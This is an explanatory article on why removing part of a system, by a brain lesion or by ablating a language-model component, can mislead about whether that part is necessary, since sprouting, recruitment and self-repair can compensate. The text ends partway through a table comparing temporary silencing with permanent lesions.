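# Compensation after lesions and ablations: what removing a part shows about whether it is necessary

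## Lesions, ablations and three meanings of "necessary"

A lesion is damage to part of a nervous system, or the removal of that part, by accident or by experiment. For more than a century, neurologists have used lesions to work out what the parts of the brain do. If a patient loses an ability after losing a region, they infer that the region contributed to it. Researchers who study artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, reason in the same way from ablation. They replace the output of one part of a trained network with zero, an average or a value from another input, and see what changes. In both fields, the inference can fail because the remaining parts may change in ways that reduce the effect of the removal, which is called compensation. A part that normally performs a function can then look unnecessary for it.

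Paul Broca and Carl Wernicke established the lesion method in the nineteenth century by linking losses of language to damage in particular areas of the brain. In a later case, surgeons removed part of the medial temporal lobe, mainly the hippocampus, from a patient known as H.M., who afterwards had severe difficulty forming new memories. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* recounts how the study of H.M. by Brenda Milner and colleagues led to the inference that the hippocampus plays a crucial role in acquiring memories. Such evidence is appealing because it is causal. A brain scan can show that a region is active during a task, but a region can be active without affecting the result. However, researchers can't control the damage a stroke causes, and small earlier strokes or existing impairments may account for part of the deficit.

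A single deficit could also mean that the injury made the patient worse at everything. Neuropsychologists therefore look for dissociations, where a lesion impairs one function and spares another. *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques in animals, describes the stronger form, a double dissociation, in which a lesion elsewhere has the opposite effect. Such evidence from brain damage has separated language from navigation, reasoning, mathematics and the understanding of other minds, according to He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024). But a lesion also disturbs intact regions connected to it, by changing blood flow, chemical signalling and the balance of excitation and inhibition. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* concludes that finding the lesion on a scan does not locate the lost function.

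Ablation has a shorter history than lesion studies. The connectionists who revived neural networks in the 1980s switched off units at random and found that performance declined gradually, much as it does in a damaged brain. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, contrast this with targeted ablation, which removes chosen units to test a hypothesis about what they do.

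### Neurons and circuits

A neuron is a cell that communicates by electrical pulses. It receives input from other neurons, and when the input is strong enough it fires a pulse along its axon, the fibre that carries its output. The axon ends in synapses, junctions where the signal passes to the next cell, usually by a chemical. Some synapses excite the receiving neuron, making it more likely to fire, while others inhibit it. A circuit is a group of neurons, connected by synapses, that carries out a particular function.

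In a living circuit, synapses strengthen and weaken, and surviving axons can grow new branches after an injury. A month after a nervous system loses a part, the wiring of what remains may therefore have changed.

### Inside a transformer

A language model takes a text and computes how likely each token (a word or a piece of one) is to come next. Most current language models are transformers. One run of the model from text to prediction is called a forward pass. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine what each step of the forward pass computes.

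The model first turns each token of the text into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running total that passes through all the layers of the network. Each layer adds to the total in two ways. Its attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text, each head with its own pattern of which positions count. Its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of simple artificial neurons, then transforms the information at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the result, which in words is:

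*final stream = starting vector + outputs of all attention heads + outputs of all MLPs*

The last step rescales this total and converts it into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means the token is more probable.

A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can ablate, such as a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron, or a direction in the space of vectors. Li and Subramani (2026) explain in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that components add their outputs to a shared stream, so each component can affect every later one. Interpretability researchers use "circuit" for a small set of components and connections responsible for some behaviour.

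### What an ablation replaces

To ablate a component, an experimenter runs the forward pass, substitutes another value for the component's output and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The three usual substitutes are these:

- **Zero ablation** puts in zeros.
- **Mean ablation** puts in the component's average output over a set of texts. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), for example, averages over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position.
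- **Resample ablation** puts in the output that the component produced on some other input.

Zero, mean and resample ablation remove different things. Mean and resample ablation remove the information that varies across the chosen inputs and preserve what is constant, which *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) considers an advantage when the aim is to isolate one task. A head that added the same vector on every prompt would look unnecessary under mean ablation but might look necessary under zero ablation. Zero is also an arbitrary value that can push the network far from its normal activity, so some of the damage may come from the substituted value itself. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) uses zero ablation on mathematical reasoning, where prompts vary too widely to give a faithful average, and therefore treats a large drop in performance only as evidence of necessity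 under complete removal.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place all three methods on one scale. They gave models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the attribute asserted. On the scale, +1 is a component's normal value, 0 is the midpoint at which it no longer separates true from false, and −1 is its value on the other statement in the pair. Where zero and mean ablation fall on this scale depends on the data. So two experimenters who both report removing a neuron may have removed different amounts of its signal, or even reversed it.

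The removed part must also be the one the experimenter names. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) describes a program that zeroed a head-sized slice of an attention layer's output. The layer had already mixed its heads together by then, so the program removed a blend of all of them. Natural lesions have a cruder version of this problem, since the damage may span several functional regions.

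An ordinary ablation leaves the model's weights unchanged. No part of the model grows or learns in response, and once the experimenter lifts the ablation, the next forward pass gives the original output again. If later components produce different outputs while an earlier one is missing, it is only because their inputs have changed. This is the only source of self-repair, which is compensation by later components within a single forward pass.

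### Direct and total effect

A component can affect the output by adding something to the residual stream that the final step converts directly into logits, or by changing what later components compute. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) separate these routes with two interventions. In both, they replace the component's output and compare the resulting logits with those of the intact network. To measure the total effect, they let all later components respond to the replacement. To measure the direct effect, they hold all other components at their values from the intact run.

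An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect. A researcher can measure the direct effect without an ablation, because the final stream is a sum that includes each component's output. The researcher takes one component's output alone and converts it into logits, keeping the final rescaling fixed.

Either the total effect or the direct effect can be the larger of the two. In the model that McGrath and colleagues studied, ablating an early layer had a large total effect and almost no direct effect, as one would expect if later layers are the main users of its output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, illustrate the opposite case with a head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. If ablating the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, changes later in the network must have made up the remaining 0.3.

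### Contribution and necessity

Suppose part A supplies 10 units of drive to some behaviour and part B supplies none. When an experimenter removes A, B's contribution rises to 8. An experimenter who asks whether A was necessary could mean any of three things.

A's **current contribution** is what it supplies in the intact system, which is 10 units regardless of what happens after its removal. A has **immediate necessity** if the behaviour fails as soon as A is removed, and **lasting necessity** if the behaviour still fails after the rest of the system has had time or training to adapt. In this example, the behaviour fails if drive is below 5 units, so whether A is necessary in either sense depends on how fast B responds. The table adds a case in which B never responds.

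| How B responds | Loss at first | Loss a day later | Immediately necessary? | Lastingly necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Over a day | 10 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Within the same computation | 2 | 2 | No | No |

If B takes a day to compensate, an experimenter who tests early and late sees both the loss and the recovery, and can infer that something took over. If B compensates within the same computation, the experimenter can't test before it does, and observes a loss of only 2 units even though A was supplying all 10. The result would be the same if A had supplied only 2 of the 10 units and a neighbour with constant output had supplied the other 8.

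He and colleagues distinguish permanent lesions from temporary inactivation, which researchers achieve in humans with magnetic pulses through the skull and in animals with light-based techniques. A brief inactivation comes closer to testing immediate necessity, since the system has little time to reorganise. A patient seen long after an injury may show only the 2 units that never came back. *Structure–function relationships across scales* adds that the patient's age at onset and how fast the damage grows can affect how the brain reorganises to compensate, and that clinicians often have no data from before the lesion.

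The strongest claims for lesion evidence do not account for this difference. In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) claim that lesions reveal which computations are "truly necessary", and that stroke shows what the remaining tissue cannot adequately compensate for. This describes lasting necessity, which suits their data from people with chronic aphasia, a persistent impairment of language after a stroke. They disrupted layers of a 13-billion-parameter model that handles images and text, gave it the same picture-naming and sentence-completion tests as the patients, and used its errors to predict where a person with such errors would have brain damage. The predictions matched the lesions of patients with similar errors better than chance in 67% of the naming conditions and 68.3% of the completion conditions.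 This is decent evidence that the two systems can break down in similar patterns. It is weaker evidence about necessity, because the patients' brains had had time to adapt, while the model could not adapt because its weights were fixed.

The standard definition in interpretability research doesn't mention time. Barez and colleagues define a component as necessary for a behaviour if removing the component makes the behaviour disappear. They score necessity as 1 minus the ratio of performance after the ablation to performance before it. If drive is the measure of performance, A scores 1 on the first day when B is slow and 0.2 when B is fast. With fixed weights, the score can only measure immediate necessity, because testing lasting necessity would require retraining the network without the component.

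Li and Subramani refine the score in another way. Removing any large set of components does some harm, so they subtract the harm done by removing a random set of the same size and type. Across five models, the circuits they found at the level of heads and MLP blocks were clearly necessary by this measure for five of six tasks. The circuits were much less specific: with one of the two methods for finding them, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than ablating the circuits of other tasks. A neuropsychologist would call that a failure to find a dissociation. The random control guards against mistaking general damage for a particular role, but it does not correct for a fast B, which would still lower A's score.

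### Compensation and redundancy

A behaviour can also survive a removal without any remaining part changing. Suppose A and B each supply 10 units all the time, and the behaviour still needs 5. After the loss of A, B goes on supplying 10. This is redundancy, because each part can support the behaviour alone and neither has to change when the other is lost. In the earlier example, B compensated for the loss of A by increasing its supply from 0 to 8. McGrath and colleagues draw this distinction for language models and report finding active self-repair in addition to redundancy.

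The behaviour survives in both cases, so telling them apart requires measuring B before and after the removal. This is easy in a network, because the experimenter can run the same input with and without the removed part and record every component. For a stroke patient, there is usually no earlier recording of B to compare with.

If a behaviour survives the removal of a part, that part may have been idle, it may have had a redundant partner, or it may have produced the behaviour alone until another part took over. If the behaviour fails, the part may have supplied what is now missing, or its loss may have disturbed other parts that did.

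## How surviving neurons form new connections after injury

When an injury severs an axon in the adult brain or spinal cord, the cut end rarely grows back to its target, but surviving neurons can still form new connections. Intact axons near the damage can grow extra branches, a process called collateral sprouting, and cut axons can do the same from the part still attached to the cell body. Some new branches contact neurons that have lost their usual input. Others contact relay neurons that still reach the old target, completing a detour around the damage. This growth takes days to months, so it affects tests of whether a part is necessary in the long term much more than tests of whether it is immediately necessary.

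### The first days after a cut

Cutting an axon harms the cells at both ends. The neuron whose axon was cut has undergone axotomy, and its signals no longer reach the target. The target has undergone deafferentation, a loss of input, because the detached part of the axon dies and its synapses disappear.

Researchers at the University of Seville have followed the next steps in the motoneurons (neurons that drive muscles) that turn the eye towards the nose. The two main inputs to these cells come from the abducens nucleus, a brainstem centre for horizontal eye movements, and a vestibular nucleus, which processes signals about head movement. Both inputs carry information about where the eyes point and how fast they move.

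*Matching between adult neurons*, the Seville group's summary of its findings in Atlas of Science, reports that synapses covered less of the motoneurons' surface one day after the vestibular input was cut, and even less by 48 hours. From the second day, the motoneurons contained more neurotrophins, proteins that promote neuron growth. By 96 hours the number of synaptic terminals was rising again. The group proposes that motoneurons release neurotrophins at their synapses, and that surviving abducens axons take them up and carry them back to their cell bodies, which then make the molecules needed for growth. The order of events fits this proposal but does not prove it.

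*BDNF Influence on Adult Terminal Axon Sprouting after Partial Deafferentation* (2023) tests the growth signal more directly. Four days after the same cut, the stained terminals still covered much less of the motoneurons than in intact animals. The researchers saw no such reduction in animals whose eye muscle they had injected with BDNF, a neurotrophin. So extra BDNF can protect or restore terminals, although the motoneurons' own supply may be too small or too late to do the same.

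The abducens input compensates for loss of the vestibular input better than the reverse. *Relative contribution of lateral vestibular neuron and abducens internuclear neuron inputs* (2023) reports that in cats, cutting the vestibular input weakens the eye-movement signals in the motoneurons' firing for only five to seven days, until sprouting from the intact abducens axons makes up the loss. Recordings two months after the cut resemble those from intact animals. Cutting the abducens input causes larger and longer-lasting deficits, and the vestibular axons compensate only in part. Neurotrophins rise after either cut, so a missing growth signal can't explain the difference. The Seville group attributes it to the abducens nucleus sending many more axons to these motoneurons. Normal firing therefore depended on the vestibular input only until the abducens axons compensated for its loss.

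### Filling the vacant space

In 1969, Geoffrey Raisman provided early evidence that surviving axons can replace lost connections in the adult brain. In rats, he cut one of two inputs to the septal nuclei, a group of cells deep in the front of the brain. Under the electron microscope, he found that axons from the other input had taken over vacated synaptic sites.

Much of the later work used the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampal region whose inputs end in separate layers. Axons from the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring area, fill the outer part of one layer, and axons from mossy cells, which lie within the dentate gyrus, fill the inner part. If researchers remove the entorhinal input, they can see any mossy cell axon that grows into the outer part. In *Re-innervation of the Denervated Dentate Gyrus*, Del Turco, Paul and colleagues (2019) did this in slices of young mouse brain kept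 alive in culture. Mossy cell axons covered about 31% of the layer's width in uncut slices and about 95% two weeks after the cut.

Age strongly affects how much surviving neurons sprout. Paul, Hildebrandt-Einfeldt and colleagues (2021), in *Maturation-Dependent Differences in the Re-innervation of the Denervated Dentate Gyrus*, compared slices cut after 14 days in culture with slices cut after 28. The band of mossy axons grew to 2.45 times its normal width in the younger slices and to 1.16 times in the older ones, where the change was not statistically significant. In living animals, too, sprouting is strong in juveniles, moderate in adults and weak in old age. Experimenters who make the same lesion in animals of different ages may therefore disagree about how much the lost part matters.

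A full layer of synapses also does not guarantee that the old function has returned, because mossy cells do not carry the signals that the entorhinal cortex used to send. According to Paul and colleagues, sprouting can return a neuron to its usual range of firing, preserve its dendrites (the branches that receive input), and restore the flow of information if the new axons are of the same kind as the lost ones. In the dentate gyrus, mossy axons could restore normal firing and preserve dendrites without restoring the flow of information.

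### A model of growth that restores activity

Markus Butz and Arjen van Ooyen built a computer model in 2013 in which neurons rewire only to restore their own activity. They used it to explain how the visual cortex changes after damage to the retina. Each simulated neuron has a stock of axonal elements, which can become outgoing connections, and of dendritic elements, which can become incoming ones. Its calcium level, C, serves as a running average of its recent firing. The stock of each kind grows or shrinks at this rate:

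*growth rate = ν × [2 × exp(−((C − ξ)/ζ)²) − 1]*

Here ν is the maximum growth rate. The rule has two thresholds, a minimum level of activity and a target level. ξ is halfway between them, and ζ sets the width of the curve so that growth is zero at both. A neuron grows new elements when its activity is between the thresholds. It retracts them when its activity is below the minimum or above the target, and retraction above the target lowers its activity.

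Suppose the minimum activity for growth is 0.2 and the target activity is 1. A neuron that loses part of its input and falls to 0.6 grows new elements at the maximum rate, ν. Its free dendritic elements pair at random with free axonal elements, mostly from nearby cells. As connections form, its activity rises and growth slows, stopping when activity reaches 1. A neuron that falls to 0 loses elements at 58% of the maximum rate.

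Butz and van Ooyen found that repair worked best when dendritic elements could grow at lower levels of activity than axonal elements. The neurons that had lost the most input then grew dendritic elements, while neurons at the edge of the damaged area, which had more input, provided the axons. Recovery therefore spread inwards from the edge.

The model explains how neurons can return to normal firing without any plan for which neurons should connect. It fits the eye-movement motoneurons in one respect, since they regained normal firing after losing an input. But in the model, a neuron's growth depends only on its own activity. The intact abducens neurons had no obvious shortage of activity, so their sprouting is easier to explain with the Seville group's proposal that deprived cells signal other neurons to grow. Growth in the model also doesn't depend on what the activity represents, so a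 neuron can return to its target level through the wrong input, and nothing in the model would then lead it to connect to the right one.

### New branches on the wrong cells

Dhar, Brenner and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal dynamics of lesion-induced axonal sprouting and its relation to functional architecture*, watched axons sprout in living mice to see whether new branches favour the right targets. They studied climbing fibres, axons that run from the brainstem to the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement. In a mature mouse, each Purkinje cell (the main output cell of the cerebellar cortex) normally receives one climbing fibre. The researchers used a toxin to kill some of the neurons these fibres grow from and imaged the surviving fibres through a window in the skull for up to 13 weeks.

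Surviving fibres sprouted within a week, and the rate at which they reached new Purkinje cells peaked at four weeks. Of 101 new endings in one group of mice, 49 appeared in the first four weeks. The researchers could measure the distance to the parent fibre for 30 of these, and 27 of those 30 lay within 45 micrometres of it, the width of a few cell bodies. Each ending did most of its growing within three weeks of appearing.

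The cerebellar cortex is divided into strips with different sensorimotor functions, and a protein called zebrin II marks the borders. Dhar and colleagues made the strips visible in six mice, and in all six some fibres grew across a border. Endings in a foreign strip grew as large as those in the home strip, so the fibres showed no preference for functionally relevant cells. The fibres did, however, form more synaptic area on nearby Purkinje cells than on distant ones. Since cells with related functions often lie close together, this could preserve some of the old organisation by accident.

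Dhar and colleagues measured anatomy but not movement, so their results don't show whether the stray connections did any harm. They note that sprouting elsewhere contributes to temporal lobe epilepsy.

An animal can also pass a behavioural test when its new connections match the old ones poorly. In *Skin Reinnervation by Collateral Sprouting Following Spared Nerve Injury in Mice* (2024), Jeon, Pradeep and colleagues cut two branches of the nerve to the hind paw and left a third intact. Several kinds of intact fibre, including pain fibres, spread into the numb skin, but two kinds of light-touch fibre showed no convincing sprouting in eight weeks. The mice still regained their sensitivity to a fine point pressed against hairy skin on the paw, so a researcher who used only that test would have concluded that they had fully recovered.

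### A detour in the mouse spinal cord

The spinal cord offers better evidence that new connections can serve a lost function. *Formation of somatosensory detour circuits mediates functional recovery following dorsal column injury* (Granier, Schwarting and colleagues, 2020) examines the pathway that carries touch and proprioception (the sense of where the limbs are) from a mouse's forepaw. Its sensory neurons have their cell bodies in clusters beside the spinal cord. Their axons run up the dorsal column, a bundle at the back of the cord, to the cuneate nucleus in the brainstem. They also send side branches into the cord's grey matter, where some contact relay neurons with axons of their own to the cuneate nucleus, so an indirect route exists before any injury.

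The researchers cut the dorsal column on one side at C2, the second segment of the neck from the head. This severed the direct route from the forepaw but left the relay neurons connected to the cuneate nucleus. They then lowered each mouse towards the edge of a table and scored how well it reached out with the affected paw. They also scored how well the paw grasped a thin stick. Two days after the cut, the mice did badly on both tests. Their grasping was similar to that of uninjured mice from three weeks onwards, and their reaching was similar by six weeks.

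To look for a detour, the researchers used a virus to label sensory axons that enter the spinal cord at C6. They also injected a modified rabies virus into the cuneate nucleus, where it spread backwards across one synapse and labelled the neurons that send input to the nucleus. They compared uninjured mice with mice examined 3 or 12 weeks after the cut.

At both 3 and 12 weeks, the severed sensory axons had more side branches below the cut. At 3 weeks, they contacted a larger share of relay neurons and made more contacts on each neuron they reached. Total contacts were more than 300% above the uninjured level at 3 weeks and more than 200% above it at 12. Between 3 and 12 weeks, the share of relay neurons with contacts seemed to fall, while the number of contacts on each contacted neuron held steady or rose. Granier and colleagues compare this to the pruning of excess connections during development.

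A contact in these counts is a swelling on a sensory axon that lies against a relay neuron. More than 70% of the swellings contained synapsin-1, a protein found in the terminals that send signals, so most were probably synapses. The counts do not measure how much information crossed them. The share of excitatory relay neurons with contacts did not change, but the share more than doubled among two classes of inhibitory neurons. Granier and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that these inhibitory cells might quieten other inhibitory cells in the cuneate nucleus, so that more excitation reaches the thalamus, the next stage on the way to the cortex.

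The timing is only loosely consistent with a role for sprouting in the recovery. The mice took behavioural tests at 7, 14, 21, 42 and 84 days, but the anatomical measurements came only from 3 and 12 weeks. Grasping had already returned to normal by 3 weeks, so the measurements can't establish whether the branches grew before or after grasping improved.

### What the second cut removed

To test whether the recovery depended on the detour, Granier and colleagues made a second cut after 12 weeks at C4, below the first cut and above the point where the C6 axons enter. By day 88 after the first injury, the mice had lost the ability they had recovered. The paired comparison was clear for grasping (p = 0.002, 13 mice) and borderline for reaching (p = 0.0488, 12 mice).

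The C4 cut would almost certainly have impaired an uninjured mouse too, because it would have severed the direct route to the cuneate nucleus, much as the C2 cut did. Granier and colleagues report no uninjured mice that received only the C4 cut. Such a group would show how much damage the cut does by itself, but not where the recovered function came from. In the recovered mice, the direct route had been gone for 12 weeks, so the second cut must have disturbed something else.

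New branches are the obvious explanation, but the C4 cut also severed any old branches that left the same axons between C4 and C2. The mice may have come to rely more on those old branches after the injury, which would be recruitment and would require no growth. The second spinal cord operation could also have lowered their scores through swelling or damage to neighbouring tissue, since the mice took the test within days of it. The researchers intended the cut to sever all the sprouted branches, but any that left the axons between C6 and C4 should have survived it. If those branches were useful, some of the recovery should have remained.

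A sham operation, in which surgeons expose the cord at C4 without cutting it, would test whether the surgery itself had an effect. Researchers could test the detour by briefly silencing the relay neurons in both uninjured and recovered mice. If only the recovered mice got worse, the relay neurons would have become necessary after the injury. As it stands, the experiment is good evidence that recovery depended on tissue that the C4 cut damaged, and weaker evidence that it depended on newly grown branches.

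### Detours and spared axons in the motor system

Researchers had already found detours in the corticospinal tract, which carries commands for movement from the cortex to the spinal cord. In rats with a partial cut at chest level, severed axons that had served the hindlimbs sprouted in the neck. There they contacted two kinds of relay neuron, long ones whose axons passed the injury and short ones whose axons did not. Over 12 weeks, the contacts on the long neurons persisted and those on the short neurons disappeared. This is the clearest case of pruning in favour of useful connections. In the cerebellum, by contrast, misplaced endings grew just as well as the others, possibly because a climbing fibre on a foreign Purkinje cell still drives a working cell, while a contact on a short relay neuron cannot carry commands past the injury.

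Uncut axons can also contribute. In 2001, Weidner and colleagues cut the main, dorsal part of the tract on both sides in rats and found that axons in the spared ventral part sprouted onto motoneurons. This growth strengthened a surviving route that reaches motoneurons without a relay.

Several such changes can follow one injury. Kerschensteiner, Bareyre and colleagues (2004), in *Remodeling of Axonal Connections Contributes to Recovery in an Animal Model*, produced a single inflammatory lesion in the corticospinal tract to imitate multiple sclerosis. Axons formed a detour above the lesion, local neurons sprouted around it, and spared axons branched more below it. In the motor cortex, more neurons joined the group that controls the affected muscles. When all these changes happen in the same weeks as the recovery, a correlation between recovery and any one of them is weak evidence that it was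 responsible.

The growth can be extensive in monkeys. *Extensive spontaneous plasticity of corticospinal projections after primate spinal cord injury* reports that after researchers cut halfway through the spinal cord of adult rhesus monkeys, sprouting from axons that cross the midline restored 60% of the original density of corticospinal axons. Hand function and walking also improved. *Reorganization of corticospinal tract fibers after spinal cord injury in adult macaques* (Nakagawa, Ninomiya and colleagues, 2015) reports that after a one-sided lesion lower in the neck, new branches grew preferentially into the layer that contains motoneurons. These monkeys gradually regained skilled use of the hand. Both results support a link between sprouting and recovery, but testing whether the sprouting is necessary would require removing the new branches while leaving the rest of the cord alone.

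Adult rodents have less capacity for some of this growth. *Reorganization of Intact Descending Motor Circuits to Replace Lost Connections After Injury* (2016), a review, reports that in week-old mice, intact corticospinal axons sprout across the midline after damage to the opposite side, but that this response is much weaker in adults. At one week, the tract is still growing, and the spinal cord does not yet produce many of the molecules that later inhibit growth.

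### The dispute over cortical maps

The best-known claim about rewiring after injury concerns the primary somatosensory cortex, which contains a map of the body. Adjacent fingers have adjacent patches, and the face's patch is near the hand's. In experiments on monkeys, researchers removed the input from a finger or a larger part of the body, and found that the deprived patch responded to touch on the body parts mapped next to it. Textbooks came to describe this as a takeover of unused cortex. If that is right, the function of a patch before an injury may be a poor guide to its function afterwards.

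Tamar Makin and John Krakauer dispute this in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023). They point out that lip touch evokes much weaker activity in the monkeys' deprived hand area than in the lip area, and that studies of human amputees have found no compelling evidence of face activity in the missing hand's cortex. Some amputees report feeling a touch on the face as a touch on the missing hand. Other researchers had taken these reports as a sign that the face had taken over the hand's cortex, but Makin and Krakauer suspect that suggestion explains many of them. When researchers also touched other parts of the body, or tested people with both hands, the sensations were not specific to amputation.

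Most earlier studies compared amputees with other people. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025), a team led by Makin scanned three adults before a planned amputation and for up to five years after it. In the scanner they moved their lips and fingers, and after surgery they tried to move the fingers of the missing hand. The hand and lip maps stayed in place, with no sign that the lip map had expanded into the hand area. The preprint version also compared brain activity when participants tried to move the missing hand with activity when they only imagined moving it. The two differed, which makes it less likely that the hand map reflected imagination alone.

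Askham (2025), in *Adult human cortex does not reorganize after amputation*, reports how Hunter Schone, one of the investigators, explains the conflict with the monkey experiments. The earlier researchers assigned each patch of cortex to whichever body part evoked the strongest response. After an amputation they could not touch the missing finger, so they assigned its patch to a neighbouring body part, even if the patch had always responded to that part. On this account, the experiments had unmasked old connections, and the cortex had not acquired a new function.

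Ben Godde, a neuroscientist outside the team, agrees that old connections become unmasked but considers the resulting change in responses a form of reorganisation. He told Askham that the participants' limbs were already injured before the first scan, so they may have lost sensation, and their brains may have reorganised, by then. He also objects that trying to move a hand activates the map through commands from the brain, whereas the monkey experiments used touch. Makin replies that moving the lips stimulates their touch receptors, so the scans should have shown any shift in the lip map.

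Makin's reply is strong on the lips, but it does not show how the missing hand's cortex would respond to touch on other parts of the body, such as the upper arm. As for the earlier loss of sensation, a neuroscientist quoted by Science Media Centre España notes that before surgery the three participants had the same cortical maps as people without amputations. This is evidence against a large change before the first scan, although three people are too few to exclude a small one. The evidence now goes against a wholesale takeover of the hand area by the face, at least in adults who lose an arm. There may still be smaller changes in how strongly neurons respond, and Makin accepts that her method can't rule them out.

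Axons may sprout below the cortex even when the cortical map stays stable. Granier and colleagues cite work in monkeys in which sensory axons branched more in the spinal cord after the loss of a hand. They also describe conflicting results from the cortex of rodents. Electrical recordings made long after a dorsal column cut showed that the hindlimb area no longer responded to touch on the hindlimb, and that forelimb responses had not spread into it. Brain imaging in rats did show such a spread after larger spinal injuries. The spread could have come from new axons or from existing connections that had become strong enough to detect.

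## How circuits recover without growing new connections

Injured circuits can also recover by using the connections they still have, sometimes within hours. One mechanism is recruitment, in which surviving connections carry more of the signal than they did before the injury. Another is homeostatic regulation, in which a neuron adjusts its own excitability or synapses until its activity returns to its usual level. Both can begin on the day of the injury, so an experimenter who first tests an animal two days later may miss a deficit that has already disappeared.

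### The swim circuit of a sea slug

*Tritonia diomedea* is a sea slug that escapes danger by repeatedly flexing its whole body. Three types of neuron generate the rhythm: the dorsal swim interneurons (DSI), cerebral neuron 2 (C2) and the ventral swim interneuron (VSI). Each cycle has three steps:

1. DSI excites C2, and the two fire together.
2. C2 excites VSI.
3. VSI inhibits DSI and C2, which ends the cycle.

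The second step depends on a commissure, a bundle of axons that connects the two sides of the nervous system. C2 and VSI both send axons through it. In most animals, C2 excites VSI mainly at synapses on the far side, and the resulting pulses travel back through the commissure to VSI's cell body. C2 also has synapses onto VSI on the near side, but their direct effect is mostly inhibitory. Cutting the commissure therefore removes the excitation that the rhythm needs and leaves the inhibition, which works against the rhythm.

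Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz (2016), in *Recruitment of Polysynaptic Connections Underlies Functional Recovery of a Neural Circuit*, made this cut in 13 animals and paired each with an animal that had a sham operation. An observer who did not know which animals had been cut put salt solution on their backs and counted the flexions in each swim. The cut animals lost an average of 4 flexions and regained 3.7 within about a day. Eleven of the 13 improved. One animal could not swim after the cut, but made five flexions five hours later and seven after 19 hours.

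The sham animals lost only 1 flexion on average but then gained 2.2, so some of the improvement in the cut animals probably had nothing to do with the commissure. Sakurai and colleagues point out that the cut animals with the largest losses also gained the most, and that the sham animals showed no significant correlation between loss and gain. This argument is weaker than it looks because the score soon after surgery is used to calculate both the loss and the gain. An animal that swam badly by chance on that test would seem to have lost more and recovered more.

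Isolated brains keep producing the swim rhythm in a dish, so experiments on them avoid the effects of surgery on a living animal. Disconnecting the commissure shortened the rhythm from an average of 4.3 cycles to 2.8 within an hour. Over the next 10 to 30 hours, the average rose to 3.5. Only 23 of 51 brains recovered well, which the researchers defined as a rise of at least 25%, and 11 got worse. In those 23, the rhythm began to improve after two or three hours, and by five hours it was not significantly different from its original length.

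### What replaced the lost excitation

The same laboratory had earlier suggested that C2's direct synapses onto VSI on the near side changed from inhibitory to excitatory, but C2 could also have excited VSI indirectly, through other neurons. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers bathed the brain in a salt solution that makes neurons harder to fire and stimulated C2 and DSI. Relay neurons stay mostly silent in this solution, so VSI's response comes mainly from the direct synapses. These direct responses changed a good deal overnight, but the changes did not correlate with recovery.

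In normal saline, however, where relay neurons could fire, VSI's response to stimulating C2 and DSI together, as happens during a swim, grew most in the brains that recovered most. The change in VSI's response accounted statistically for two thirds of the variation in recovery (R² = 0.67, 30 brains). VSI also received more small excitatory inputs from unidentified neurons. C2 could already evoke such inputs before the cut, when they contributed little to VSI's firing, so the circuit recruited an existing route.

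The evidence for this explanation is still correlational. Nobody has identified the relay neurons, so nobody has tested whether silencing them in a recovered brain makes the rhythm fail again. The tests of the direct synapses also used only 13 to 18 brains each, too few to rule out a modest contribution from those synapses.

A day after the cut, VSI still fired less than before. In the second burst of a swim, it averaged 37.5 pulses before the cut, 16.5 shortly afterwards and 19.5 the next day. The last average includes brains that recovered poorly, but it suggests that much of the rhythm can return while VSI's bursts remain weak.

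### Why the same cut affects some animals more

Some animals swam almost normally straight after losing the commissure. Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz had earlier disconnected it in isolated brains (*Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility*, 2014). Two of the brains had similar rhythms beforehand, with six VSI bursts each, but afterwards one produced two bursts and the other five.

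The stronger the inhibitory synapse from C2 to VSI on the near side, the more bursts the brain lost (R² = 0.44 in 26 brains). To test whether this synapse caused the difference between brains, the researchers used a dynamic clamp, a device that injects current into a neuron to imitate a change in a synapse. Strengthening the inhibition made the impairment worse, and weakening it made it milder. Neither change affected the rhythm while the commissure was intact.

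The commissure was therefore much closer to being immediately necessary in some animals than in others, although all of them had swum normally with it intact. The strength of the inhibitory synapse predicted the initial loss, but the later recovery tracked the growth of the indirect excitation instead. Experimenters who tested only one or two animals could reach very different conclusions about how much the commissure matters, depending on which animals they chose.

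Mammals also show signs of equally fast changes. Sakurai and colleagues cite work in mice in which, within 30 to 50 minutes of a stroke, the undamaged side of the cortex responded more strongly to touch on the limbs. They also cite cats that could walk again within 24 hours of a complete cut through the spinal cord, provided they had already lived with a cut through half of it. The first injury seems to have prepared the cord for the second.

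### Silencing a region and destroying it

Recruitment replaces a lost signal with a similar one from another route. But sometimes the neurons that lose an input need only the excitation it supplied, and they can recover by becoming easier to excite. Otchy, Wolff and colleagues found evidence of this in *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (2015), which compared temporary silencing with permanent lesions in rats and zebra finches.

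The rats had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get water, and each did so with its own precise sequence of paw movements. The researchers injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the motor cortex on the side that controls the paw the rat mainly used. The finches had learned a courtship song, a fixed sequence of syllables whose timing comes from a brain area called HVC. The researchers silenced or destroyed Nif, a smaller area that sends excitatory input to HVC.

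| Manipulation | Animals | First test | Learned skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex silenced | 5 rats | 1.5 hours later | Severely disrupted |
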